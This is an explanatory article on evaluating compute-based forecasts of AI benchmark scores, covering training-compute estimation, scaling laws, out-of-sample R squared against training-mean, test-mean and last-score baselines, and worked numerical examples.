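# Out-of-sample R squared for AI capability trends: do compute-based forecasts of benchmark scores beat a flat mean?

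## Background: benchmarks, training compute and held-out models

A compute-based capability forecast predicts an AI model's score on a benchmark test from the amount of computing power used to train it. Forecasters plot the scores of existing models against their training compute, fit a curve to the points and read off the predicted score at some larger amount. The practice developed around language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because bigger training runs have tended to produce better ones. Checking such a forecast requires models that were not used to fit the curve and a simple baseline prediction to compare it with. The simplest baseline is the flat mean forecast, which predicts that every later model will get the average score of the earlier ones.

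### Scores and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models, usually by the share they get right. Belshaw, in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*, quotes a description of GPQA, a typical benchmark, as 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA Diamond is a subset of these questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, and the maximum is 100%. Any curve fitted to the scores has to stay between these two values. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most benchmarks saturate, meaning that models reach the maximum, within years or even months of their introduction.

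Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Some developers publish the figure. For the rest, outsiders estimate it, and the usual method needs only two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the internal values that training adjusts, and the tokens, or word fragments, that it reads in training. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research institute that keeps a large database of models, gives the reasoning. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

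$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with repeated text counted each time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V2 has 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

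The other method multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the developer achieved, typically 30–50% in large runs. For Llama 3-70B, the two methods give 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 9.8 × 10²⁴, and Epoch AI records a value in between. The uncertainty is much wider when a company discloses little. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a factor of more than five.

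Charts of scores against compute almost always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten (an order of magnitude) takes up the same width. Scores stay on an ordinary percentage axis. One reason for the logarithmic axis is the wide range of compute. Our World in Data reports that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that the highest estimate is now roughly 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On an ordinary axis a metre long with Astra at the far end, Llama 2-70B from 2023 would sit less than a millimetre from zero. The other reason is that a fixed gain per tenfold increase in compute becomes a straight line, which is easy to fit and tempting to extend. Along such a line, each further gain of that size takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

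### A real chart: GPQA Diamond

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plots benchmark scores against training compute for Epoch AI. Below about 10²⁴ FLOP, most models do no better than guessing, and some do worse because they fail to follow the answer format. Above that point, scores rise by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, they rise by about 17 percentage points but scatter much more widely around the trend.

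A few rows from Epoch AI's accompanying data give a feel for the scatter on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |
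| o1-preview | September 2024 | unknown | 70% |

The Llama models' scores rise roughly in line with the trend, but GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 don't fit it. GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, it should have scored about 16 points higher, but it scored 9 points lower. Measurement noise of two or three points per score is too small to explain that difference. The likelier explanation is the eleven months between the two models. Denain notes that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute, and attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and designs.

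The last row matters more for forecasting. Many of the best models are missing from the chart because nobody outside the companies knows their training compute. In the accompanying data, which run to September 2024, every model that scored above 51% on GPQA Diamond lacks a compute figure. The 12-point slope therefore describes only models whose compute is known, most of which have openly published weights. A forecaster who applies it to the leading closed models is assuming that it holds for them too. The gap hasn't closed since. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data, and many of these are the newest leading models.

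### Loss is more regular than scores

Much of the confidence in compute-based forecasting comes from a different quantity. Language models start out by pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text; lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its compute, size or data, and the best-known scaling laws are about loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in the notation above is

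$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model gets more parameters and more text, at rates set by the fitted constants α and β. If a developer splits a compute budget optimally between parameters and text, the loss above E falls as a power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by the same fraction. Researchers have found this pattern across many orders of magnitude. Extrapolation still needs care because small errors in the fitted constants cause larger forecast errors the further the forecast extends, as Lourie and colleagues also warn.

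A trend line for benchmark scores is a curve fitted to past scores and extended to later models. A good loss law doesn't guarantee a good trend line, partly because the two usually cover different sets of models. Researchers tend to fit a loss law to one family of models, trained by one recipe on the same data. Trend lines like Denain's cover models from different companies and years, so they mix the effect of compute with every other difference between the models.

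Scoring also adds a kink to the curve of benchmark score against compute, because a model gets no credit on a multiple-choice question until the right answer becomes its top choice. Its loss can therefore improve for a long while with no visible effect on accuracy. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) describes this as accuracy staying at chance until loss falls to an "emergent" level. The flat stretch below 10²⁴ FLOP on GPQA Diamond looks like an example of this.

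Scores on many tasks also change irregularly with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared scores with pretraining loss on 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. The 39% is the share of tasks where a simple curve describes the existing data well. It doesn't measure how well the curve would predict a new model's score.

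After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and working code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of this stage. According to figures from Kaplan's post given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149.

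Forecasts of loss can also be wrong when they follow it over time instead of across sizes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI has published for its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecast that extended the earlier line would have missed most of the later drop.

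### Fitting the past and predicting later models

A curve that fits the scores of past models may not predict those of later models well, or even better than a constant would. In an invented example, four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 27, 29, 33 and 41 percent on a four-option test. Three forecasters then predict the scores of two larger models. The first notices that the margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing doubles each time (2, 4, 8, 16) and extends that curve. The second extends the best-fitting straight line, and the third predicts the average of the four scores for both models.

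| Training compute (FLOP) | Actual score | Doubling curve | Straight line | Flat mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 27 | 27 | 26 | 32.5 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 29 | 30 | 32.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 33 | 33 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 10²⁵ | 41 | 41 | 39 | 32.5 |
| 10²⁶ (later) | 46 | 57 | 44 | 32.5 |
| 10²⁷ (later) | 50 | 89 | 49 | 32.5 |

The doubling curve fits the four early models perfectly. On the two later ones it is off by 25 points on average, while the flat mean, which ignores compute, is off by 15.5. The curve has the larger error even though it correctly predicted that scores would keep rising. The straight line fits the early models slightly worse than the curve but predicts the later ones far better.

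An in-sample result measures how well the curve fits the four early models, whose data shaped it. An out-of-sample result measures how well the curve predicts the two later ones, which are held-out models, meaning they were left out of the fit and used only to test its predictions. People often summarise either kind of result with R squared, roughly the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for. In-sample, a straight line chosen to minimise squared error can never do worse than the average of the same data, because a flat line at that average was one of the lines available. This guarantee does not extend to held-out models, where the fitted line can do worse than a flat mean.

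A forecast can beat the flat mean and still be inaccurate. Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% on GPQA Diamond, and adding 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, up to the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra, gives about 68%. Leading models now score above 90%, so the extrapolation falls more than 20 points short. The 20 models with known compute in the 2023–24 data averaged about 33%, and a flat forecast at that level would have missed by nearly 60 points. The flat mean is easy to beat when scores keep climbing, so a trend line that can't beat it is useless, and one that does may still be too inaccurate for planning.

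### Who relies on these forecasts

Independent forecasters extrapolate capability trends to judge how fast AI will advance. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden extrapolated benchmark scores to larger language models, and he later checked how the predictions were doing. Such follow-ups are too rare. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* is more typical. It relates training compute to the length of the tasks that models can complete, and its author suggests that superintelligence is very far off if the trend holds. The fit has an in-sample R squared of 0.73, which the author admits is not very good, and it leaves out o1, o3 and the Claude 4 models for lack of compute data. Errors in these forecasts lead people to overestimate or underestimate how much time there is to prepare.

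The laboratories have a more immediate stake. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposes loss as a metric for shared safety standards. Decisions about scale also involve very large sums. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Wrong extrapolations have already wasted compute. An influential 2020 scaling law implied that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues write that early language models were under-trained as a result. In 2022 other researchers found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

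Governments rely on the link between compute and capability when they write compute thresholds into law. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sets out the case for such rules, which is that larger training runs produce more capable models and more capable models carry more risk. Epoch AI thinks compute was a reasonable proxy when the EU drafted the Act, since pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute, but says the proxy has been breaking down as developers rely more on other methods.

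If the link between compute and capability is looser than legislators assume, a compute threshold can let dangerous models through. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss fairly capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it backed California's AI safety bill SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. However, a lower threshold gives regulators more models to deal with. Even at 10²⁶, Epoch AI projects that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make the threshold difficult to operate.

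## Calculating out-of-sample R squared against a mean

Out-of-sample R squared measures how far a forecast improves on a simpler reference forecast for the same held-out models. The forecaster subtracts each predicted score from the actual one, squares the differences and adds them up, then does the same for the reference. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and gives large misses extra weight. The statistic is one minus the ratio of the two sums:

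$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - b_i)^2}$$

Here n is the number of held-out models, y is a model's actual score, ŷ is the trend line's prediction of that score and b is the reference's prediction. If the reference is a flat mean, b is the same for every model.

### Reading the result

A value of 1 means that the trend line predicted every held-out score exactly. At 0, its squared errors have the same total as the reference's, so the forecaster gained nothing by fitting a line. At 0.75, the total is a quarter of the reference's, so the errors are about half as large in points. Below 0, the reference did better. In the background section's invented example of four early models and two later ones, the straight line gets 0.99 against the flat mean. The doubling curve gets −2.36 because its squared errors total 3.36 times the flat mean's.

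The statistic has no lower limit, because a forecast can be arbitrarily wrong and the reference can be almost exactly right by luck. If the reference matches every held-out score, the denominator is zero and any forecast error sends the value to minus infinity.

*The out-of-sample $R^2$* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines the statistic as a comparison of two prediction models, one of which ignores all the predictors. It gives three reasons why the simpler model might predict better: the predictors contain too little information, the sample is too small to fit the other model well, or the other model is the wrong kind for the task. In the paper's data on 62 rapeseed plants, the same 5,000 gene measurements gave an $R^2$ of 0.72 for leaf width and −0.02 for root system width. A negative value for a compute trend line could likewise mean that compute doesn't matter much for that benchmark,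 that the forecaster had data on too few AI models, or that the forecaster chose a bad curve.

Small samples are a serious problem here, because estimating a slope adds error that a plain average avoids. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, works out how strong a relation has to be before a fitted line can be expected to beat the mean. The calculation assumes that the analyst holds out one observation at a time and predicts it from the rest. For a single predictor such as compute, and if no observation has more influence on the line than any other, Tipton's formula simplifies to

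$$\rho^2_{\min} = \frac{3n - 2}{n^2}$$

where n is now the number of models in the data and ρ² is the true share of variance in scores that compute accounts for. With 20 models, compute has to account for at least 14.5% of the variance. With ten the threshold is 28%, and with five it is 52%. It rises further when a few observations sit far from the others, as the largest training runs would on an ordinary compute axis. Tipton notes that transforming a predictor often helps, and taking the logarithm of compute is a transformation of this kind.

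These thresholds apply when the held-out models resemble those used to fit the line. Extending the line to larger, later models magnifies the effect of any error in its slope, but if scores are rising, the mean of the earlier scores also becomes a much worse forecast.

### A worked example

Suppose three earlier models, trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, score 30, 45 and 60 on a benchmark. The best-fitting straight line rises 15 points per order of magnitude of compute and passes through all three scores, so its in-sample R squared is 1. Extended to 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the line predicts 75 and 90. Two later models trained with those amounts of compute score 72 and 80.

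| | Actual score | Trend line | Training mean | Last score | Test mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 72 | 75 | 45 | 60 | 76 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 80 | 90 | 45 | 60 | 76 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 109 | 1,954 | 544 | 32 |
| Line's R squared against this reference | | | 0.94 | 0.80 | −2.41 |

The line misses the two later scores by 3 and 10 points, so its squared errors add up to 9 + 100 = 109. The flat mean forecast is 45, the average of the three earlier scores. It misses by 27 and 35 points, and its squared errors add up to 729 + 1,225 = 1,954. The line's R squared against the training mean is therefore 1 − 109/1,954, or 0.94. The last-score forecast is 60 for both models, which is the score of the latest earlier model. It misses by 12 and 20 points, and the line's R squared against it is 0.80. The test mean is 76, the average of the two later scores. It misses each by only 4 points,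 and the line's R squared against it is −2.41.

The same two predictions can therefore score very well or very badly depending on the reference, so a published R squared means little unless the reference is stated. The test mean also differs from the other two references because a forecaster could not have calculated its value of 76 without the later models' scores.

### Why the two means disagree

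The gap between 0.94 and −2.41 follows from a short piece of algebra. Let m be the average of the held-out scores and c any constant forecast. Each error of the constant splits into two parts:

$$y_i - c = (y_i - m) + (m - c)$$

Squaring this and adding up over the n held-out models gives three terms. The middle one is 2(m − c) times the sum of the deviations from m, and deviations from an average always sum to zero. That leaves

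$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - c)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - m)^2 + n\,(m - c)^2$$

The squared error about the training mean therefore equals the squared error about the test mean plus n times the squared gap between the two means. In the example, the gap is 31 points, and 32 + 2 × 31² = 1,954. The gap accounts for 98% of the flat mean's squared error.

This makes the training mean very easy to beat in a rising series. Guessing 70 for both later models, without looking at compute, would have given an R squared of 0.95, slightly better than the line. Predicting the two scores in the wrong order, 80 and then 72, would still have given 0.93. A high value against the training mean mostly shows that the forecaster correctly expected higher scores and was roughly right about how much higher. It is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape.

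With the test mean as the reference, the gap disappears from the denominator, leaving only the variation among the later models. The comparison becomes a much harder test of whether the curve can predict the differences between those models. The line did this badly, predicting that the larger model would score 15 points higher when the real difference was 8. Its predictions were also 6.5 points too high on average, which still counts against it, although the test mean has no average error by construction. The same algebra splits the line's total squared error of 109 into 84.5 from this average error and 24.5 from the error in the predicted difference. If the line had been right on average, its R squared against the test mean would have been 0.23.

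The training mean is the right reference for testing whether a compute trend beats a flat mean, because it is the flat forecast someone could have made at the time. The test mean is a useful second check when there are many held-out models and their compute varies a lot, but it is nearly useless with only two models.

### The effect of spread

R squared can also change a great deal while the size of the errors stays the same. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and it has the same units as the scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n turns it into

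$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{s^2 + g^2}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the held-out scores, roughly their typical distance from their average, and g is the gap between that average and a constant reference. g is zero when the reference is the test mean. The table gives the result for a forecast with an RMSE of 10 points.

| Standard deviation of held-out scores | Against the test mean | Against a training mean 30 points lower |
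|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 8 points | −0.56 | 0.90 |

All four values describe forecasts with the same RMSE. Measured against the test mean, R squared falls from a good value to a negative one when the held-out models have similar scores. This is common near the top of a benchmark, where many models score just below the maximum. Measured against an old training mean, R squared hardly depends on the spread of the held-out scores, because the gap between those scores and the training mean is much larger. That gap grows as the forecast extends further into the future, so R squared can stay high even as the errors in points increase.

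The rough GPQA Diamond extrapolation in the background section shows how lenient a comparison with a flat mean can be. It predicts 68% for a single held-out model that scores 90%. Few people planning around the forecast would be satisfied with a 22-point error, but the flat mean misses by 57 points, so out-of-sample R squared is still 0.85.

Schaefli and Gupta (2007), writing about river models, point out that readers need a reference value to interpret measures based on squared errors properly. How much error is acceptable also depends on the use. They note that a 10% bias may be unacceptable in a study of climate impacts but less of a concern in real-time flood forecasting.

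### Where the versions come from

Several fields arrived at nearly the same formula and chose different references, mostly because their data behave differently.

In hydrology the usual reference is the mean of the observations that the model is meant to match. Nash and Sutcliffe (1970), in *River Flow Forecasting Through Conceptual Models Part I*, wanted a way to compare models that estimate river flow from rainfall, since researchers often presented results in ways that made comparison impossible. They treated the squared deviations of the observed flows from their own mean as the "no model" value, and defined a model's efficiency as the share of that initial variance it accounts for. When a hydrologist applies this to a new stretch of record, the reference is a test mean. That seems reasonable for a river whose average flow changes slowly, because the new average will be close to one the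 hydrologist already knew, but benchmark scores have no such stable average.

Nash and Sutcliffe also wanted to know whether adding a part to a model was worthwhile, so they measured the share of the remaining squared error that the new part removes. If the simpler model has an efficiency of R₁² and the extended one R₂², this share is

$$r^2 = \frac{R_2^2 - R_1^2}{1 - R_1^2}$$

The result equals the R squared computed with the simpler model as the reference, so the formula can convert published values. In the worked example, R squared against the training mean is 0.722 for the last-score forecast and 0.944 for the trend line. The formula gives 0.80, which matches the table's value for the trend line against the last score. The conversion works for any two forecasts whose R squared values use the same reference and the same held-out models.

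The measure became standard in hydrology, though Gupta et al. (2009) warn of systematic problems when modellers tune a model to maximise it or other measures related to mean squared error.

Finance researchers compare forecasts with the mean of past returns, updated as new data arrive. In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) responded to a claim that historical average returns almost always forecast the US stock market better than regressions do. For each month, they compared the forecast from a regression estimated on data up to the previous month with the average return up to the previous month, so both forecasts used only what an investor could have known at the time.

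The same procedure changes the worked example a little. After the first later model scores 72, the mean of the earlier scores rises from 45 to 51.75, and a refitted line predicts 87 for the next model instead of 90. The line's R squared against the updated mean is 0.96. The last-score forecast gains much more from the update because it now predicts 72 for the final model, and the line's R squared against it falls from 0.80 to 0.72. For a fair comparison, a forecaster who updates the line should also update the reference.

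An out-of-sample R squared that is good in finance would be very poor for benchmark scores. One of Campbell and Thompson's predictors, a ratio of smoothed company earnings to share prices, had a monthly out-of-sample R squared of 0.43%. They calculate that an investor who used it could have raised average monthly portfolio returns by about 36%, partly by taking more risk. They argue that regressions with large R squared values would be too profitable to believe. Monthly returns mostly fluctuate unpredictably, so their historical average is much harder to beat than the average of a rising series of benchmark scores.

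Campbell and Thompson also note that the expected out-of-sample R squared is slightly negative when returns are unpredictable, because the regression involves estimating an extra coefficient. A result of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence that the predictor works.

Chemists who predict the activity of molecules from their structure call the statistic Q squared and have competing definitions of it. The first uses the training mean and the second uses the test mean. The third divides the average squared error on the test molecules by the average squared deviation of the training molecules from their own mean. For the worked example, the three give 0.94, −2.41 and 0.64. *Chemometric QSAR Modeling and In Silico Design of Antioxidant NO Donor Phenols* uses the first definition and treats anything above 0.5 as efficient prediction. It also notes the weakness derived above, that the value rises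 as the test molecules' activities move away from the training mean. The third definition avoids this because its denominator doesn't depend on which molecules the chemist holds out. Its drawback for AI models is that the spread of a few old scores sets the scale for judging every later forecast.

The statistical theory mostly assumes that old and new observations come from the same population. Hawinkel and colleagues, for instance, estimate the reference's squared error without new data by multiplying the variance of the observed outcomes by (n + 1)/n, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated mean. Their derivation requires old and new observations to have the same expected value, which they don't when benchmark scores are rising. In the worked example, the variance of the three earlier scores is 225, so the estimate is 300, but the flat mean's average squared error on the later models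 is 977. Using the estimate would lower the line's R squared from 0.94 to 0.82. Forecasters who test a trend should calculate the reference's errors on the held-out models.

Alexander et al. (2015) raise a related concern about cross-validation, in which analysts repeatedly hold out part of a dataset and predict it from the rest. They say it tends to overestimate predictive power because the molecules that chemists have data on are rarely a truly random sample. Similarly, future AI models aren't a random sample from the same population as today's models.

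### A fold at minus eight

Using the test mean as the baseline can produce absurd values of R squared when the held-out set is small. In *Figuring Out Figure 1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simmons (2026) traced one such case in a psychology paper. Participants imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go. Some imagined that they had paid for the ticket, others that it was free. The model predicted each rating only from the participant's group, so it could hardly have overfitted (mistaken noise for a pattern).

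The paper evaluated the model by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the participants into ten groups, or folds, and predicts each fold from the other nine. The paper's version then averages the ten R squared values. For one university's sample of 113 people, the average was −0.88. Simmons found that a single fold, with an R squared of −8.08, accounted for most of that negative average. The model used to predict that fold was almost the same as the one used to predict the first fold, which had an R squared of 0.02.

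The difference came from the eleven people in the bad fold. Most of them answered 9, nobody answered below 7, and their mean was 8.73, compared with 6.91 in the training data. The test mean therefore predicted their answers almost perfectly, and the model did far worse by comparison. Because the answers varied so little, the algebra above implies that the same predictions would have had an R squared no lower than about −0.12 against the training mean.

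When Simmons split the sample into three folds instead of ten, the average out-of-sample R squared rose from −0.88 to 0.03, even though each model was fitted to less data. The model's errors in rating points were nearly identical for new people and for the people it was fitted to. Across all 15 samples in the paper, average absolute error differed between the two groups by at most 0.06 points on the nine-point scale.

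Tests of AI trends often have only a handful of held-out models, so they are vulnerable to the same problem. Adding up the squared errors from all folds before dividing, instead of averaging a separate R squared for each fold, partly fixes this. Simmons found that this raised the lowest value in the paper from −0.88 to −0.15. In simulations by Hawinkel and colleagues, the summed version was unbiased, while averaging per-fold values computed against the test mean gave results that were far too low in small samples and still somewhat too low with 100 observations. They also provide a standard error, which matters even more when there are few models.

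Software defaults can hide the choice of reference. Simmons reports that a widely used Python package compares predictions with the test mean, while the most common cross-validation package in R squares the correlation between predicted and actual values and so never returns a negative number. The squared correlation equals R squared in ordinary in-sample regression, but Tipton shows that the two differ out of sample. A correlation ignores errors of level and scale, so the R method gives 1 for the worked example, while the Python method gives −2.41. The R method would also give 1 to the forecast that put the two models in the wrong order, because squaring removes the minus sign. To get 0.94, a forecaster has to supply the training mean separately.

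### Combining several benchmarks

Adding up errors across the folds of one benchmark is safe, but adding them up across different benchmarks can inflate R squared. Some benchmarks are harder than others, and when the baseline is a single overall mean, those differences in difficulty count as variation the forecast has explained.

Suppose that earlier models averaged 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. Two later models score 84% and 88% on the easy benchmark and 26% and 30% on the hard one. A forecaster who ignores compute and predicts each benchmark's old average has squared errors that add up to 216. Predicting the overall training mean of 50% for every score gives squared errors that add up to 3,576, so the forecaster's R squared against that mean is 1 − 216/3,576, or about 0.94. Against each benchmark's own training mean, the R squared is exactly 0, because the forecaster predicted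 those same means.

The fix is to give each benchmark its own reference, then sum the squared errors across benchmarks in both the numerator and the denominator. But benchmarks where scores moved a lot dominate these sums, so a good forecast on one fast-rising test can hide poor forecasts on several slow ones. Listing the value for each benchmark reveals this, but values based on two or three models can be as erratic as Simmons's fold. It is better to report both the pooled and per-benchmark values, along with the errors in points.

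### Errors in points

Mean absolute error is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their direction. In the worked example it is 6.5 points for the trend line, 31 for the training mean and 16 for the last score. The trend line's RMSE is 7.4 points, slightly higher than its mean absolute error because squaring gives the 10-point error more weight.

If one forecaster misses four models' scores by 5 points each, and another predicts three exactly and misses the fourth by 20, both have a mean absolute error of 5, but their root mean squared errors (RMSEs) are 5 and 10. RMSE is more informative when one large miss would do more harm than several small ones, for example when a developer is deciding which safeguards to have ready before a training run ends. Mean absolute error gives a better idea of the typical miss and is less sensitive to one model with a badly wrong compute estimate.

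Readers can judge both directly. An error of 7 points means the same thing whatever the baseline, although 7 points near the top of a benchmark may represent most of the remaining mistakes. R squared is better for testing whether a forecast beats a baseline, or for comparing benchmarks whose scores vary by different amounts. Because it squares the errors, it also makes improvements look larger. The line's mean absolute error is 79% lower than the flat mean's, while its R squared is 0.94.

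In real data, a measure of fit can be a poor substitute for a measure of error. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, trained small language models of different sizes and fine-tuned them on nine language tasks. For each task, they fitted a straight line to the error rate against the number of parameters, both on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict the score of a larger model with 85 million parameters. The table shows four of the tasks.

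| Task | In-sample R squared | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 0.998 | 89.3 | 88.0 |
| RACE | 0.916 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| MRPC | 0.763 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| BoolQ | 0.749 | 70.8 | 71.5 |

RACE had a much better fit than BoolQ, yet its prediction was 5.7 points too low, while BoolQ's was only 0.7 points too low. In a second test, Ivgi and colleagues fitted the six smallest sizes and predicted the next two. The average error was 4.5% of the actual score on RACE and 2.0% on MRPC, again the reverse of what in-sample R squared would suggest. Always giving the more common answer to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions scores 62%, and even the largest model scored less than 10 points above that. When scores barely change with size, a line can predict them closely even if it explains little of their variation. These figures are not out-of-sample R squared values, and converting them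 would require the earlier models' scores.

### The last score as a harder baseline

A trend line that beats the flat mean may still be less accurate than assuming that scores won't change. The last-score forecast tests for this by using the most recent or best earlier score as the prediction. If a compute-based forecast of the next frontier model can't beat it, the compute data and fitted curve added no accuracy over simply reusing an earlier score.

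The forecaster has to decide in advance which score counts as "last". In the GPQA Diamond data up to September 2024, the best score was o1-preview's 70%, but the best among models with known compute was 51%. A trend line fitted only to models with known compute will look much better against 51%. The last-score baseline works well for a sequence of frontier models, but it will overshoot if the later models include small, cheap ones. A compute trend has a better chance of beating the baseline on such a mixed set, because it can predict that a small new model will score below a large old one.

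Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, provide evidence on how much more accurate the last score can be than a mean as a forecast. They tested 19 open models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, on 12 datasets of dated questions, including sets based on news stories, patents and court cases. Each forecasting method used a model's scores from earlier periods to predict its score on the next period's questions. They ran a similar monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, using published results for 28 models. The table gives mean absolute errors in points on a 100-point scale.

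| Forecast | 12 datasets, yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Straight line over time | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Last score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2, an AI forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

In the yearly test, forecasting with the last score gave an error about a third lower than forecasting with the historical mean. On LiveCodeBench it was 45% lower. The straight-line forecast is the most useful comparison for judging capability trends. Its yearly error was 11% lower than the historical mean's but 38% higher than the last score's, so a test against the mean alone would have made it look successful. In the monthly results on the 12 datasets, however, the straight line beat the last score.

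These results are about baselines and do not directly test compute as a predictor. Each series follows one fixed model as the questions get newer, so the training compute never changes. Scores in these series can rise or fall, whereas forecasters usually fit compute trends to successive models that get better. The advantage of using the last score as a baseline could be larger or smaller for those trends.

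Thomas and colleagues also found that a forecast with lower errors isn't always better for choosing between models. In the monthly test, the last score had a 20% lower error than the historical mean but was worse at picking the model that would do best in the next month. Most of its advantage came from errors that all the models shared, such as when a month's questions were unusually hard. When the researchers removed the shared part, leaving only the differences between models, the advantage shrank to 3%.

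## Assembling compute figures and benchmark scores

A forecaster has to choose compute estimates, scores and models before fitting a curve, and these choices can change R squared from poor to excellent. The table shows this using the first fifteen models, in alphabetical order, that have a compute figure in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond data. Each row gives the best-fitting straight line for a different selection of these models.

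| Models included | Number | Points per tenfold increase in compute | In-sample R squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 6.8 | 0.29 |
| All except GPT-4, GLM-4 and Mistral Large | 12 | 10.5 | 0.48 |
| Only those that beat every model with less compute | 5 | 7.9 | 0.81 |
| Only Meta's own Llama models | 5 | 13.8 | 0.91 |

The slopes differ from Denain's 12 points partly because Denain used a larger set of models and measured the slope only above 10²⁴ FLOP.

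### Disclosed and estimated compute

The three models missing from the second row have some of the least certain compute figures. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Mistral Large from a press report that training cost less than €20 million, assuming a price of €1.90 per chip-hour and 30% of peak speed. GLM-4's developer, Zhipu AI, disclosed the number of training tokens but not the number of parameters, so that estimate relies on an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters. The GPT-4 figure comes from secondhand reports.

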